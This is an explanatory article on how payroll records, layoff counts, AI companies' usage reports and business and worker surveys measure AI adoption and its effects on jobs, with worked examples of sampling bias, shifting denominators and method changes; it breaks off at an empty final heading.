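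The value of 0.05 is an illustrative assumption. Nobody knows the true correlation for ADP, and it will differ from one question to the next. Even a small correlation can matter. Among 130 million workers, random selection would typically produce a correlation of about 0.0001, which is why random samples work so well. If ρ stayed at 0.05, doubling the coverage to 40% would raise the equivalent random sample only from 100 to about 270.

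Weighting helps only as far as it removes the correlation between being an ADP client and growing faster. If ADP's clients grow faster only because more of them are in fast-growing industries, weighting by industry solves the problem. It doesn't if they grow faster because well-run firms tend to outsource their payroll, since no official table records which firms are well run. A constant skew also does less damage, because it largely cancels out in month-to-month comparisons. That may be why ADP's data track trends better than shocks, which can affect its clients more or less than other employers.

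The best-known demonstration is a survey run through Facebook that asked about 250,000 Americans a week in spring 2021 whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the answers with official counts of people vaccinated. By May the survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high, yet its published margin of error was tiny because the sample was so large. At its worst, the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A poll by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 respondents a week was much more accurate because it recruited them more carefully.

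A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round also overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points, so being run by the government does not protect a survey from error when few people reply. The count of actual vaccinations revealed both errors.

### What payroll records add: the "Canaries" study

Payroll data are more useful for questions that researchers cannot answer at all with official surveys. The household survey includes too few young programmers to study, but ADP's payroll records cover large numbers of them, which made *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* possible. That paper has influenced the American debate more than any other study of AI and jobs.

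Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a subset of ADP's records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They keep only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that clients joining or leaving ADP do not look like hiring or layoffs. They match each job title to an occupation, rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into five groups. Then they follow employment by age within each group from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

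The November 2025 version reported a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. The estimate compared workers within the same firm, so a company that cut employment by a tenth in every occupation would not contribute to the fall. A company would contribute only if its employment of young people fell more in exposed jobs than in other jobs. This was meant to rule out the possibility that exposed workers happened to be at firms having a bad year.

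The latest version, from August 2026, leads with a simpler calculation. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, employment in the exposed groups is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. This does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

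On the new measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The headline figures of successive versions, 13%, 16% and 19%, overstate how quickly it widened because only the last uses this measure.

Exposed young workers did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate, so the gap comes from firms hiring fewer of them. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to carry out tasks outright, and was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work. Base pay hardly moved, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in these occupations.

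#### Was it AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and not as proof that AI is the cause. Critics have offered several other explanations.

The decline may have begun too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue for an earlier start in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were already losing ground, but reply that this followed a boom. Compared with the least exposed jobs, the most exposed ones gained about 13 percentage points from 2018–19 to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 came afterwards. This answers the claim that the whole decline is a return to normal, but doesn't show what caused the later losses.

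Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and might have affected the same jobs. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the estimate, from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. But the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may not capture how higher rates affected software companies. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

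Education is a harder explanation to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, it falls from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic disrupted these young people's schooling, so employers may have become warier of recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people acquire at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. Both explanations fit the data, and there is little chance of telling them apart with these records because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

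The dispute over remote work bears most directly on whether private data can be trusted. Lambert and Schindler, using Revelio's profiles, found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on ADP's records and found the opposite, with the AI effect growing and the remote-work effect shrinking. One difference is that Revelio infers seniority from job titles and profiles, whereas the ADP analysis uses age. Both datasets are huge, but neither is representative enough to settle which result is right.

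#### Is it true of the whole country?

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations. To see how much this matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's largest household survey. In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the official survey, the difference was 2.2 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

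The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23 points in one and 21 in the other. But in education, health and public administration, the official survey shows exposed jobs growing faster by 24 points, while ADP shows them growing more slowly by 7. ADP has relatively few workers in these sectors, but a rough calculation from the published sector figures suggests that giving each sector its national weight would reduce ADP's overall gap only from about 13 points to 11. The remainder comes from differences within sectors, which weighting by industry cannot fix.

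The official survey also has a problem, because the Census Bureau changed its method for estimating immigration in 2024, which altered the survey's weights. Comparing raw respondent counts gives a gap of 4.7 points instead of 2.2, still much smaller than ADP's figure. Young people's prospects in exposed office jobs seem to have worsened considerably, but the 19% should not be read as a national estimate.

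#### What outsiders can check

ADP's records are confidential, and the researchers agreed not to publish them. ADP has also stopped supplying data to the Federal Reserve, which had used the records for its own research. Outsiders can download results by occupation from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which the lab updates monthly with ADP Research. The researchers share their code on request.

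With these results, a critic could group occupations by a different exposure score and see whether the pattern survives. The critic could not check in the individual records how job titles became occupations, or how the researchers filled in the roughly 30% of titles that were missing. When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen improved these steps for the 2026 version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the simple comparison barely changed but the within-firm estimate did. With the same filters as in August 2025, the relative fall for the most exposed fifth went from about 11% to about 5%, which is no longer statistically significant. For the next most exposed fifth it held up, at about 12%. The researchers acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about the role of AI and about how far the results generalise. They deserve credit for reporting the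 change, since nobody outside the team could have found it.

Independent tests have to rely on other data. Tucker, in a Census Bureau working paper that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found broadly consistent patterns by age and industry in government administrative records, but those records do not include occupation, so the test is indirect. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, with different definitions and timing, and finds a result compatible with the size of the payroll estimate. However, the survey reaches so few young workers in exposed jobs that a wide range of results would have been compatible.

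### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Journalists often cite a simpler number, the count of job cuts that US employers announce. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, compiles this count and records the reasons employers give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 28% of these to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, put the AI total at 20,992 for the month and 142,393 for the year so far. The AI total for all of 2025 was 54,836.

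The monthly figures vary widely. Employers had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI by the end of July. They attributed fewer than 9,000 more in August, September and October combined, then more than twice that many in November alone. A handful of large companies can cause these swings. Consumer products firms announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Procter & Gamble said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The Challenger count records announcements, so cuts planned over four years can all be counted in a single month, and some may never happen.

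Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count of job cuts attributed to AI reflects what employers say and does not independently measure the cause of each cut. In the article, Elena Magrini, an economist at the job-ad company Lightcast, responds to the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse by saying "we are not seeing that in the labor data". A rise in the AI total could mean that AI is eliminating more jobs, or that more executives find AI a convenient explanation. Total announced cuts were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, so the AI share would have risen even if the number of AI cuts had stayed the same.

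Challenger's layoff count can also understate AI's effect on jobs, because an employer that only reduces hiring has no layoffs to announce. If employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs is falling mainly through reduced hiring, as payroll records suggest, most of that change will never appear in a Challenger report.

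## What do AI companies' usage reports measure?

AI companies have records of who uses AI, at least for their own customers, which payroll files and layoff announcements do not show. Three of these companies publish regular figures. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude by task and purpose. OpenAI Signals does much the same for messages to ChatGPT. Microsoft's AI User Share instead estimates how many people in each country use any AI service, based on telemetry, the data that software sends its maker about how people use it.

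The three sets of percentages have different denominators, which makes them easy to misread.

| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals | Microsoft AI User Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A conversation, or a request from another company's software | A message | A person |
| 100% means | All sampled conversations or requests | All sampled messages | Everyone aged 15–64 in the country |
| Rival services | No | No | Yes |
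| Main gaps | Claude use that runs through other companies' cloud services | Company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Countries where few Windows users share telemetry |

Someone who sends 50 messages a day counts 50 times as much in OpenAI's figures as someone who sends one, but each counts only once in Microsoft's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's data are therefore more useful for studying what people do with AI, and Microsoft's for studying how many people use it.

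### How Anthropic turns conversations into statistics

Anthropic takes one sample from its chat service, Claude.ai, and another from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic (2026) treats the Claude.ai sample as consumer use and the API sample as mostly business use. Claude reads each anonymised transcript, answers the same list of questions about it, and matches it to one of O*NET's occupational tasks. Anthropic adds up the results and releases shares by task, country and US state.

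If a teacher asks Claude to repair a faulty spreadsheet of marks, the closest matching task may be "modifying software to correct errors", which was the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 6% of conversations. The request would then count under computing occupations, although no programmer was involved. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs, and its user survey suggests that these can differ greatly from the occupations their requests are counted under. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

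In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) added five measures, which it calls economic primitives:

- the skill level of the user's request and of Claude's answer
- the complexity of the task
- how much autonomy the user gave Claude
- whether Claude succeeded
- whether the purpose was work, coursework or personal

Anthropic measures success by having Claude judge from the transcript whether Claude did the job, so the measure misses later failures, such as code that crashes the next day. After comparing its measures with outside benchmarks, Anthropic described them as "directionally accurate". They are good enough to show that Claude fails more often on longer tasks, but a precise success rate would need better evidence.

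The same report found that use was highly concentrated in a few tasks. Claude.ai conversations covered more than 3,000 tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. The ten most common tasks in API traffic accounted for 32% of that traffic. Office and administrative tasks rose three percentage points in three months, to 13% of API traffic. Anthropic takes this as a sign that businesses are automating work such as email and document processing.

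### A falling share can hide growth

Computing tasks, most of them coding, fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November 2025. Anthropic publishes shares of a sample, not the total number of conversations, so the drop doesn't show that people were using Claude.ai less for coding. The table uses Anthropic's shares and invented totals to show what would have happened if total use had doubled.

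| | March 2025 | November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 million | 200 million | +100% |
| Coding conversations | 40 million | 68 million | +70% |
| Other conversations | 60 million | 132 million | +120% |
| Coding share | 40% | 34% | −6 points |

Coding grows by 70% here, and its share falls only because everything else grows faster. The break-even point is easy to calculate:

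40% ÷ 34% = 1.18

If total use grew by more than 18% over those eight months, the number of coding conversations rose. AI use was spreading quickly in 2025, so the number probably did rise.

Data from GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, also suggest growth in AI coding. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI coding agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Much of this growth happened outside chat windows, and some programmers may have moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If so, coding's share of Claude.ai use could fall because people were handing more of their coding to AI.

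Anthropic's comparison of countries has the same limitation. Its AI Usage Index is a ratio of two shares:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

Denmark scored 2.1 in the January report, which means people there used Claude about twice as much as expected for the country's population. The score would still be 2.1 if use doubled in every country.

### How a change of method breaks a series

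By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude, because so much work had moved to agents that run for a long time with little supervision. It began sampling conversations every day, introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produces, and combined chat with Cowork, one of its agent products, in its main figures. It also began releasing these figures by month, separately from API traffic.

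Before this, each report used a sample from about one week. The March 2026 edition, for instance, covered 5 to 12 February. A single week can be unusual. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If Anthropic had sampled that week, tax advice would have looked like a major use of AI, and a sample from the following week would have shown that interest had collapsed.

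This casts some doubt on earlier swings in the index. Anthropic classes a conversation as "directive" when the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Directive conversations rose from 27% of the Claude.ai sample in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of a real trend towards automation. It also suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Student holidays in August may also have affected the figures, since coursework is a large part of Claude's use. With one short sample from each period, nobody can separate these explanations.

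Daily sampling largely solves the calendar problem, but it makes the new figures hard to compare with the old ones. A difference in a share between the February week and the month of May could come from a change in behaviour, the longer sample or the inclusion of Cowork. The Census Bureau created a similar break when it widened its question about AI. The usual remedy is to apply both methods to the same period and publish the difference, so that users can adjust the older figures.

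A data series can break when people switch products, even if the method stays constant. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. If 100 bloggers moved from chat to Claude Code, their message count would fall from about 1,300 to 100, while the number of blog posts stayed the same. Their sessions would also look far more automated, and they really would be delegating more. A researcher who followed only chat would miss that change, and one who pooled both products could mistake the popularity of Claude Code for a general change in attitudes.

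Anthropic rates autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest from their producing different things. The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the same model, Sonnet, so the choice of model does not fully explain it.

### What counts as one use

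The new classifier identified an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Each conversation counts once, whether Claude explained a word or built an app.

Another option is to count tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In work-related conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many. If Anthropic weighted its results by tokens, apps would look much more important and explanations much less. Both methods are defensible, but tokens measure computing effort, which is only loosely related to value. For example, conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times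 as much.

A task's measured share of AI use also depends on whether a report counts sessions or time. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Anthropic estimated that it took up 27.6% of researchers' time. A journalist could reasonably report that data analysis is about a quarter, a third or half of the activity.

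### Asking the users

Usage logs contain little information about the person typing, so in April 2026 Anthropic began surveying a random sample of Claude users. It linked each person's answers to up to 20 of their sessions between mid-May and early June. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their work. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job. The people who delegated the most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects.

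This last result doesn't show that delegating to AI helps people's careers. Enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect more. Anthropic says it can't entirely rule this out, although the result held when it adjusted for how long people had used Claude. Anthropic also warns that the data don't rule out skill erosion. Respondents reported learning as much whether they delegated a lot or a little, but people are poor judges of their own declining skills.

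The sample is far from representative of workers. About 30% of respondents had computing jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The sample also excluded light users, including people who had tried Claude and found little use for it, whose expectations are probably lower.

The published results allow a rough check on how much the shortage of women matters. Among people in similar occupations, women's share of automated sessions was 7.3 points lower than men's. If half the respondents had been women instead of 12%, the average automated share would have been lower by about:

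(0.50 − 0.12) × 7.3 = 2.8 points

That correction is modest and assumes that the women who answered resemble those who did not. The shortage of manual workers among respondents may matter more, and no similar calculation is possible for workers who don't use Claude.

### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI launched Signals in February 2026. Its October release, *Signals individual data* (2026), uses a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The messages come from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals usually manage for themselves.

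OpenAI (2026) reports that it removes identifying details from the messages and leaves out users who say they are under 18 or who have opted out of letting it train on their data. Automated classifiers then label each message by topic, such as writing or technical help, and as work or non-work. They also sort messages into "asking" (seeking information), "doing" (requesting an output) and "expressing" (sharing a view or feeling without wanting anything done). For example, "What does this contract clause mean?" is asking, and "Rewrite this clause in plain English" is doing.

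Before publishing its statistics, OpenAI drops groups that are too small and adds random noise, a technique called differential privacy, to prevent anyone from identifying individuals. Noise of 50 messages would barely affect a count of 500,000 but would change a count of 500 by 10%. Results for small countries and narrow groups are therefore less reliable than national totals for large countries.

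OpenAI's data on users' age and gender are approximate. OpenAI knows users' ages only if they have stated them. It does not collect gender, so it estimates gender from first names and leaves out names that are not typically masculine or feminine. Its world map ranks countries by messages per person and leaves out countries where OpenAI has too little data or does not operate.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported results for the second quarter of 2026. People were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. Messages involving images and other media reached 7.8% of all messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In France and Czechia, people aged 35 or over increased their share of messages by more than ten percentage points in a year. The share alone doesn't show whether more older people had started using ChatGPT, existing older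 users were sending more messages or younger people were sending fewer.

OpenAI cautions that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use, because they exclude company accounts and Codex. It reports on organisations separately, in Enterprise Signals. The exclusion affects trends as well as levels. Suppose that 30 of every 100 messages on individual accounts are about work. Some employers then buy company accounts, and 10 of those 30 messages move there. The individual data now contain 20 work messages out of 90:

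20 ÷ 90 = 22%

The work share has fallen from 30% to 22%, even though everyone is doing what they did before. As more employers pay for AI, this effect will tend to make ChatGPT look more like a tool for private life. Programmers who switch from ChatGPT to Codex likewise lower the share for technical help.

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides a guide to its method and results that anyone can download under an open licence. An outsider can recalculate a trend from these files but can't check whether the classifier labelled the messages correctly.

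### Microsoft's AI User Share

Microsoft's measure starts with people instead of messages. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The first term comes mostly from Windows computers whose owners let them send diagnostic data. Microsoft checks which of these computers visit AI services on a list that includes ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and its own Copilot. It counts only people with at least 90 minutes of activity a month. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), this includes all tracked activity, not just time spent with AI, so a regular computer user who opens ChatGPT briefly can still count.

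In some countries, especially in Europe, most users refuse to share this data. Where the opt-in rate is below the global average, Microsoft blends the country's AI usage figure with the global one. If the opt-in rate is half the average, the two figures get equal weight. For example, if 40% of the country's observed users use AI and the global figure is 20%, the blended figure is 30%. This prevents extreme estimates based on a few computers, but it also makes countries look more alike than they are.

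The second term is an index, not a true share. Microsoft estimates the number of desktop and tablet devices per working-age person, then rescales it so that the country with the lowest figure gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1, as if everyone there had a device.

Phones come last. Microsoft assumes that the balance between mobile and desktop AI use matches the balance for web traffic in general. For example, if 30% of Microsoft users in a country use AI and its device factor is 0.8, the desktop share is 24%. If mobile traffic is half of desktop traffic, the mobile share is 12%. Some people use both, and Microsoft estimates how many by assuming that the two are statistically independent:

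24% + 12% − (24% × 12%) = 33.1%

But people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely than others to use it on a phone. If every phone user in this example also used AI on a computer, the correct figure would be 24%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption could cause a slight overestimate, but the method could also badly undercount AI use in countries where people mainly use it on phones. Misra and colleagues accept that the mobile assumptions are hard to validate, but point out that these assumptions do not affect the underlying desktop trend.

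#### Current estimates

Microsoft reported that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%. The United States was at 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same release.

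The American figure rose by 1.7 points in three months, faster than the world average, but the country's rank stayed at 21st. The headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) is correct about the rank but suggests that adoption itself had stopped growing. A country's use of AI can grow quickly while its rank stays the same or falls, and this also applies to OpenAI's country rankings.

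Microsoft's figures cover 147 economies, but the 2025 paper had enough data to estimate only 111 of them separately. It assigned the rest their regional average. Nigeria, with over 200 million people, had the same figure, 8.71%, as Ghana, Benin and several of their neighbours. Our World in Data found identical values for several African countries in the later figures too, so ranking those countries would be meaningless.

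Telemetry is also sparse in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Misra and colleagues nevertheless use China to show how quickly their measure can detect change. They estimate that China's AI user share rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular model in January 2025. Use very likely surged, but the exact figures are much less certain.

Microsoft's figures for 2025 and 2026 may also not be quite comparable. Microsoft counts people who used AI "during the reported period", and it switched from half-yearly reports in 2025 to quarterly ones in 2026. A shorter period would normally include fewer occasional users, so the rise from 16.3% to 17.8% at the start of 2026 may understate the growth, unless Microsoft averages monthly figures, as it does in at least one chart. Microsoft says that "no single metric is perfect" and plans to add other indicators.

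### Is the gap between countries closing?

Microsoft reports that the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is widening. OpenAI reports that it is narrowing, with countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania catching up. Anthropic saw little change between August and November 2025.

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. Microsoft measures the gap in percentage points.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Change |
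|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% | +1.3 points |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% | +0.8 points |
| Difference | 12.1 points | 12.6 points | Wider |
| Ratio | 1.79 | 1.78 | Almost unchanged |

The North gained more points, but the South started from a lower base and grew at a slightly faster rate. Both "the gap is widening" and "the South is growing as fast as the North" describe these figures correctly.

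The companies also measure different things. OpenAI counts messages on individual ChatGPT accounts, so a few enthusiasts can move a country up its ranking without any increase in users. It also lists Oceania among the regions that are catching up, although Microsoft ranked Australia 11th in the world at the start of 2026. Anthropic's users are more technical. Microsoft's figures are the most relevant for a government deciding whether to subsidise internet access, because they include people who don't use AI. But they are weakest where a subsidy would matter most, since many of the poorest countries have only a regional average.

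### What remains hidden

Google, Meta, xAI and the main Chinese developers mostly publicise how many users they have. None of them appears to publish a regular, downloadable breakdown of what people use its AI for, comparable to the Economic Index or Signals. Microsoft's estimates include visits to Gemini, Meta.ai, xAI's Grok, DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but its national figures combine all the services. They show roughly how many people in a country use AI, but not what people use any particular service for.

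Users of different services may want different things. Claude is popular with programmers. An AI inside a social network probably attracts more casual conversation, and one inside a search engine probably gets more quick questions. Researchers who assume that people use all AI the way they use Claude will probably overestimate coding and underestimate other uses.

Outsiders also can't follow a person from one company's service to another's. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home and Claude at work appears in two unconnected datasets, so adding up the companies' user totals counts that person twice. Outsiders can't see the conversations behind the published shares either, so they can't measure how often the classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real-world use is concentrated in "a handful of labs", whose reports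 often answer the labs' own questions. Anthropic has let three outside groups design studies, but it collected the data itself.

AI companies cannot see all of AI's effects in their usage logs. A log can show that Claude drafted a report, but not whether anyone read it or whether the firm then hired one fewer analyst. In its June report, Anthropic expected AI's economic impact to be visible in employment and productivity figures as much as in its own logs. It also expected AI systems to interact with one another more often, perhaps in ways that neither people nor simple classifiers can interpret. A growing share of AI use might then involve no human request for a classifier to label.

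## Do usage logs, worker surveys and business surveys agree?

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares three survey estimates of AI use at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, the BTOS, found that about 18% of US firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of workers run by Bick, Blandin and Deming, found that 41% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs. The US part of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives in four countries, found that 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI.

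These sources give different estimates of how widespread AI use is, and usage logs differ from the worker survey on what people use it for. All the sources are much more consistent on which industries use AI most. They differ partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Who or what supplies the answer | Result, around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms | Whoever replies for the firm | 18% use AI |
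| BTOS, weighted by employment | Firms, in proportion to their staff | Whoever replies for the firm | 32% |
| *Firm Data on AI*, US part | Firms, in proportion to their staff | Senior executives | 78% use AI; 54% use language models |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | The worker | 41% use generative AI at work |
| Ramp's index | Ramp's business clients | Payment records | Share of clients paying for AI |
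| Claude logs | Conversations | An AI classifier | Shares by task, no adoption rate |
| ChatGPT logs | Messages | An AI classifier | Shares by task, no adoption rate |

### The Census Bureau's count of firms

When the BTOS first asked about AI, in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By September 2025 the share was almost 10%, up 68% in a year. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the share to 17.3%, according to EIG, a US research group. Under the new wording, the share has kept rising, to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, TechInformed reports.

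The new question raised reported AI use by a much larger factor in some industries than in others. Allen's figures imply that reported use rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could answer "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. Multiplying all the old figures by the same number would not make them comparable with the new ones, because the right multiplier would be about 2.6 for manufacturing and 1.5 for professional services.

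Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, which was very close to the actual figure.

In the 18% figure, a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 30,000. This is the right method for counting businesses, but it is a poor guide to how many people work somewhere that uses AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but provide 56% of jobs, and they use AI more than smaller firms do. A chart of BTOS results up to 9 August 2026 in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026) shows use rising from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper by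 Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), reports that weighting firms by employment raises the national figure from 18% to 32%.

That paper reports on a longer set of questions the bureau added to the survey between November 2025 and January 2026. The questions cover 15 business functions, changes to training and workflows, and reasons for not using AI (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Among firms that use AI, about 57% used it in no more than three functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace their work.

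Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. This is a share of firms, so it doesn't show how many jobs disappeared, and a few very large employers could account for most of them. Bonney and colleagues also found that reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations. Once they took these two factors into account, the number of tasks staff used AI for made no significant difference. These results are correlations, but they suggest that giving all staff a chatbot is a poor predictor of job cuts.

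### Why executives report so much more

For *Firm Data on AI*, the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University asked nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Overall, 69% reported some use of AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States.

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the study, describes the 78% as a share of businesses. Allen explains that the figure is weighted by employment, so firms using AI employ 78% of the workforce. If each of the 1,032 US responses counts equally, the figure is 69.4%.

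Allen thinks differences in samples and units are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But they don't seem to be the main reason for the 60-percentage-point gap between the two business surveys. Weighting the BTOS by employment narrows that gap by 14 points. Counting only executives who reported using language models to generate text, leaving out the other technologies on their list, narrows it by another 24. That still leaves 54% in the executive survey and 32% in the BTOS, even though the BTOS question covers more than language models.

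Differences in who answers the surveys probably account for some of the remaining 22 points. In late 2025, 10–11% of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. If all of those firms did, the unweighted figure would rise from 18% to about 29%. Respondents may also wrongly answer "no" because they don't know what their colleagues do, or because they think an occasional chatbot query doesn't count. Executives should know more, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to present their firms as efficient users of AI. In both surveys, the firms that respond may also differ from those that don't. The BTOS gets about 20,000 replies from each group of 200,000 firms.

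The worker survey can be used to test the two business surveys. According to Bonney and colleagues, firms where workers use AI for their tasks employ 41% of the workforce. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers use generative AI at work. These two figures should differ. If 30 people at a firm of 100 use AI, the firm adds 100 people to the first count and 30 to the second. The figures could both be 41% only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody at any other firm did.

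Either the people who answer the BTOS miss a lot of their colleagues' AI use, or the worker survey overstates it. Both are plausible, the second because the worker survey recruits from an online panel. The worker survey also covers government employees, whom the BTOS leaves out, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The executives' figure of 54% for language models could fit with 41% of all workers using AI, but only if about three-quarters of the workers at those firms use it.

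The worker survey's 41% includes anyone who uses generative AI in their job at all. In November 2025, 35% of workers had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. The 41% might be useful to a government planning training programs, but the 12% would probably be more useful for studying effects on productivity.

Ramp's index counts a business as an AI user if Ramp's payment records show it paying for AI, so the result does not depend on a survey respondent's memory or definition of AI. But it misses free tools and AI bundled with other software, and it counts a firm that buys one subscription the same as one that buys 1,000. It also covers only businesses that chose to use Ramp, which creates the same sampling problem as ADP's payroll data. The index is probably better at showing when businesses start or stop paying for AI than at estimating what share of all US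 businesses use it.

### Comparing tasks in surveys and chat logs

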